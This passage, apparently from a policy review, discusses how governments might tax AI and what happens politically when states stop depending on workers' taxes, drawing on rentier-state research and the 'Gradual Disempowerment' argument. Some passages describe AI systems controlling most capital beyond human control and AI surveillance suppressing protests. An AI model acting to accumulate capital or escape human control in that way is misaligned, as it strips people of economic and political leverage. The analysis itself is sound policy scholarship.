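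Another limitation of a consumption tax is that, if the government raises benefits to offset it, the tax raises net revenue only from spending that people pay for with private income or wealth. If a person lives on a state benefit of 100, a 25 percent consumption tax returns 20 to the government, but the person can now buy goods worth only 80. To restore the original living standard, the government has to pay 125, and it gets back only the extra 25. If benefits paid for half of all consumption, the rate needed to raise the same net amount would double, from 37.5 to 75 percent.

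High consumption tax rates encourage evasion and lead people to do more for themselves instead of buying goods and services. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher rates on things that are easy to monitor, such as digital services. If the consumption tax cannot be raised enough, they accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best way to reduce inequality.

### Compute taxes and token taxes

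Korinek and Lockwood judge a tax on AI by whether it falls on capital or on consumption. Compute taxes and robot taxes both fall on capital, so Korinek and Lockwood advise against them in the first stage. They compare taxing computing hardware now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) also opposes a compute tax and traces the idea to Gates's proposal.

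A token tax can work as a consumption tax if only final users pay it. A person with a chatbot subscription would pay, but a factory or a research laboratory that uses AI would not. If companies also paid the tax at each stage of production, it would accumulate in the price of the final product. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports the objection that nobody can say exactly what one token is. A tax on the price of the service avoids that problem.

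But the business exemption means that an employer who replaces staff with AI would pay no token tax. The government would collect the tax only from people who use AI privately, and a country with a VAT can already tax their subscriptions. This token tax would therefore add little that a broader or higher VAT could not.

### If AI systems absorb the output

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems control most capital and use most of what they produce to build more data centers, power plants and machines. A tax on human consumption then reaches only a small part of the economy, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

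The tax rate determines how much is taken each year and how much is left to grow. In the simplest version of the model, an AI system owns all capital, and people live entirely on the tax revenue. The best rate then equals the human discount rate, which measures how much less people value consumption a year from now than consumption today. Economists commonly put the discount rate at about 4 percent.

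The tax applies to the whole stock of resources, not only to profit. If capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year, a 4 percent tax gives people 4.8, or nearly a quarter of the growth, and leaves 115.2 for the next year. If people are less willing to postpone consumption in exchange for faster growth, the best rate in this example rises to about 11 percent.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why an AI system that humans do not control would let them tax it. The model does not answer this because it assumes the government can tax. The model makes more sense if humans still control the AI, for example through a government or nonprofit that runs it for everyone's benefit. The 4 percent is then a rule for how much the owner should pay out.

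Weinzierl finds the rest of the program less radical than it seems. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and the US income tax resembles a consumption tax for many households because it exempts much of their saving. Governments also routinely tax capital, partly because voters consider it fair. Weinzierl thinks the harder problem is what displaced workers will do, and that the answer may be to subsidize work instead of paying everyone a basic income. Korinek and Lockwood would subsidize work only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to work, such as social connection or political stability.

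### Proposals in late 2026

Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* and Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI*, both published in October 2026, give overviews of the options. Ramzanali's list includes taxes on data centers, chips, personal data, AI companies and automation, as well as general reforms such as an American VAT. Many of these would not directly replace revenue from wages. For instance, revenue from a tax on data centers' water or electricity use would rise with the number of data centers, not the number of lost jobs. Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for starting to choose between taxes before deciding what they wanted to achieve.

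Several members of the US Congress have made proposals, none of which has become law. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and use the money to create jobs, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would create a public fund from AI wealth that could pay Americans directly. Senator Ron Wyden wants to limit tax breaks for new data centers and charge a new tax to help affected communities and workers.

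Opponents of special AI taxes argue that existing taxes are enough. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that AI is unlikely to displace workers faster than the country can handle, and that governments can keep taxing income and consumption however people earn their money. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, warns against designing taxes for outlandish scenarios, but supports a shift toward taxing consumption whatever happens with AI. Korinek and Lockwood recommend the same shift because they take those scenarios seriously. Of the proposed options, a consumption tax therefore depends least on how far AI progresses, although its limits matter more as fewer people live on wages.

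For now, US tax policy mostly favors the AI industry. Ramzanali notes that the leading AI developers make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Five large technology companies that supply these developers or distribute AI products received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and some states exempt data centers from sales tax.

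## What happens politically when a state no longer depends on its workers' taxes

If a government replaced all the revenue it had lost from wages, its budget would balance, but its citizens might still lose influence over it. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers who need taxes have to bargain with the people who pay them.
2. Rulers with a large outside income, for example from oil, bargain less.
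3. Tax from a few AI companies, or income from AI capital that the state owns, would resemble oil income.
4. People whose work nobody needs would therefore lose influence, even if the treasury were full.

### Taxation and representation

The political scientist Margaret Levi pointed out in 1988 that governments rely on most people to pay taxes willingly because collecting them by force is expensive. In 1990, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes, labor and military service. American colonists who had no say over British taxes responded with boycotts, petitions and finally rebellion, as Econlib's *Taxation Without Representation* recounts.

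The anthropologist Feinman, in *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation*, describes the same pattern over thousands of years. Governments that taxed their own population broadly tended to share power, while those that relied on war booty, royal estates, slave labor or monopolized trade routes tended to concentrate it. Feinman considers the source of revenue a better predictor of how power is distributed than population size, technology or ideology. But the cause may also run the other way, since a government that already shares power may find it easier to tax.

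Taxes were only one reason elites gave ordinary people the vote. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a research review by von Knebel (2026), gives as much weight to mass armies and educated workers. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe date from around major wars, which governments could not fight without the population's soldiers and money. AI could weaken several of these reasons at once.

### What oil did to politics

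In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, described rentier states as countries that regularly receive large payments from abroad for a resource such as oil. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). In their account, the government receives most of the money, and few of its people help earn it. The government can then leave the population largely untaxed and buy the loyalty of important groups.

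In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the theory on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations, only one of which involves taxes. Governments with oil money can dampen demands for democracy with low taxes and favors, and they can pay for stronger security forces. Growth from oil also fails to bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy.

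Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that comparisons between countries can mislead, because oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, that also affect how their rulers govern. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals.

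In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross reanalyze the same data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find that since about 1980 oil wealth has made dictatorships markedly less likely to become democracies. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured much of the oil profit that foreign companies had been taking. If they are right, oil wealth hinders democracy mainly when the government controls the money.

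This evidence is about dictatorships that survive, and it is much less useful for judging whether an established democracy would lose its freedoms, which is the danger for most rich countries. There are also exceptions among dictatorships. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that the political scientist Thad Dunning found Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without it.

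Some rentier states look after their people, though on terms that the ruler sets. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) offers a better comparison, quoting research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both are autocracies with resource income of about $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt.

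### Norway

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, and it remained one. It saves its oil income in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), which Drago and Laine valued at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

Other countries' experience also suggests that the political effect of resource wealth depends on the institutions a state already had. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. By Drago and Laine's own figures, natural resources supply about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, a democracy, and about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has a long history of authoritarian rule and conflict.

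Norway still raises most of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, much of it from its workers, and it needs those workers to run its companies, schools and army. Its history shows that a democracy can manage a large oil and gas income while its people still work, but not what happens once nobody needs their work.

### From oil to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because elections force them to, and partly because they depend on their people's work and taxes. A government that taxes wages has a reason to fund schools, since more productive citizens pay more tax. If AI systems produced most of the output and revenue, the government would gain more from supporting the AI industry than from investing in its citizens. Elections might continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring voters or restricting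 their rights.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to loosen three ties between state and citizen: tax, the security forces and the law. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders that automated forces might carry out, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, it may become hard for people to understand or use.

Drago and Laine compare AI to coal or oil rather than to the plow or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop and a few companies and states are likely to control it. Whoever earns money from AI gets no return from educating or employing people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and even an oil state needs human officials and soldiers. They propose the makeup of state revenue as a warning sign.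 Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

The comparison with oil fits a government that owns AI capital better than one that taxes private companies. If rulers bargain with whoever pays, a government that depends on tax from five companies has to bargain with them. Workers lose influence in both cases, to the companies' owners under private ownership and to whoever controls the government under state ownership.

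### Where AI differs from oil

AI profits, unlike oil fields, can move abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the United Kingdom. In the model, the ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing because companies deduct the license fees they pay to foreign AI owners. Only a tax on AI revenue or on the payments as they leave the country would reach the profit. Many states would therefore not resemble Saudi Arabia, because they would lose their wage taxes without gaining an outside source of income.

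AI wealth may also be less dangerous to democracy than oil wealth because its owners can move it abroad more easily. Von Knebel describes the political scientist Carles Boix's theory that owners who can move their wealth abroad have less to fear from voters who want to tax it, and so less reason to support a dictatorship. This protection is incomplete because companies can't easily move data centers and power plants.

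People who pay no tax on wages can still vote and go to court. Pensioners, for instance, have considerable political influence although most no longer work. But Dynan and colleagues note that Social Security is politically protected because people widely believe that retirees earned their benefits through work. People who had never had a job could not say they had earned benefits this way.

Votes and court rulings also depend on people being able to resist a government that ignores them. If a government ignored an election today, civil servants could refuse to cooperate, workers could strike and taxpayers could withhold their money. Strikes and tax refusal lose their force once the state needs neither the work nor the tax. A consumption tax would not restore this leverage to people who live on state benefits, because the government would only be taking back its own money. The remaining check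 would be that officials and soldiers could refuse to carry out orders, so it would matter a great deal whether people still held those jobs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, finds their economic argument unconvincing as stated because people will still own capital, and earn a large income from it, after wages disappear. It adds that by default only a small fraction of people will own this capital. Continued human ownership is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose economic power, but it does not address the worry about people who now live on wages.

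*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts of AI risk for saying too little about the social institutions they invoke. The criticism applies to the passage on tax revenue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which uses rentier states as an illustration without weighing the evidence against the theory. The prediction that voters would lose influence is plausible, but the research on oil does not establish it for countries that are already democratic.

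### Public ownership as a source of revenue

A corporate tax already gives the government a share of every company's profit. Dynan and colleagues see three advantages in owning shares as well. First, selling off a public stake would meet more resistance than cutting a tax rate, which a narrow majority in Congress can do. Second, people may regard dividends as earnings rather than redistribution. Third, companies that avoid tax do so to enrich their shareholders, so a government that holds shares also gains from the avoidance.

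Korinek and Lockwood also value public shareholdings as insurance. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but wage taxes keep coming in. If AI replaces many workers, the shares are likely to gain value as wage tax revenue falls.

The largest current proposal is Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies. MoveOn's petition for the bill, *Tell Congress*, puts the fund it would create at nearly $7 trillion. In a survey reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

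Even a $7 trillion fund would not replace the revenue from taxes on wages. At a payout of 4 percent a year, it would provide $280 billion, or about $800 per American. That is roughly 4 percent of the federal revenue that CBO projects for 2030, and a small fraction of what taxes on wages bring in. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually. Covering that at the same payout rate would require a fund of more than $125 trillion. Public shareholdings could fund the budget only if AI companies became many times more valuable.

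### The political risk of state-held capital

If AI companies did become that valuable, a state that owned them could pay for everything without taxing anyone, but it would then be a full rentier state. Andersen and Ross date the political harm of oil to the decade when governments took the profits from foreign companies. Public ownership of AI would also deliberately give the government an industry's profits. The resistance that protects a public stake from a hostile Congress would also protect a government that no longer listened to voters.

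Critics see a more immediate problem in the government owning the companies it regulates. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would gain major control over them and a reason to make sure they never fail. The companies might welcome this. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

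Supporters of an AI fund often point to the funds in Norway and Alaska. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay into those funds. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so it holds no shares in the companies that Norway regulates, and a budget guideline limits withdrawals to about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. A fund that held half of America's AI companies would own shares in companies that the US government regulates, and Congress would have to create a limit on withdrawals.

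### A government fund or shares for individuals

Governments could instead give the shares to their citizens, an idea that Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital. Dynan and colleagues describe two versions. In one, each person receives a claim on a government fund that pays them an income in old age, but they cannot sell the claim. In the other, each person receives ordinary shares when they reach adulthood and may sell them.

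| Arrangement | Who receives the income | Who controls the capital | Main political weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on private AI companies | The treasury | Private owners | Owners gain influence and can move profits abroad |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The treasury, which may pay dividends | The government or its fund managers | The government needs nobody's consent to raise money |
| Personal claims on a fund | Individuals | The government or its fund managers | The government can change the terms |
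| Shares that people can sell | Individuals | The shareholders | Many may sell, and ownership concentrates again |

A dividend from a government fund is easy to cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Shares in a person's own name are harder to take away, because the government would have to expropriate millions of voters. But they protect their owners only as long as courts enforce property rights, and people who need money may sell early or invest badly.

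Giving citizens individual shares in companies would spread income but leave the government short of revenue. To pay for schools and hospitals, the government would have to tax the dividends, and it would then depend on its citizens' income again. This would restore only part of the leverage citizens had as workers, because the government could collect the tax from the companies before they paid anyone, and shareholders have no equivalent of a strike.

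A mixed system, with a fund for public services and personal shares for income, could limit both problems. The fund's independence would depend on the rules around it, and Dynan and colleagues warn that such rules may erode. They also warn that by the time the evidence is clear, the owners of capital may be powerful enough to block some policies. One option they suggest is a law that automatically starts public purchases of shares once capital's share of income passes a set level. A later Congress could still repeal it.
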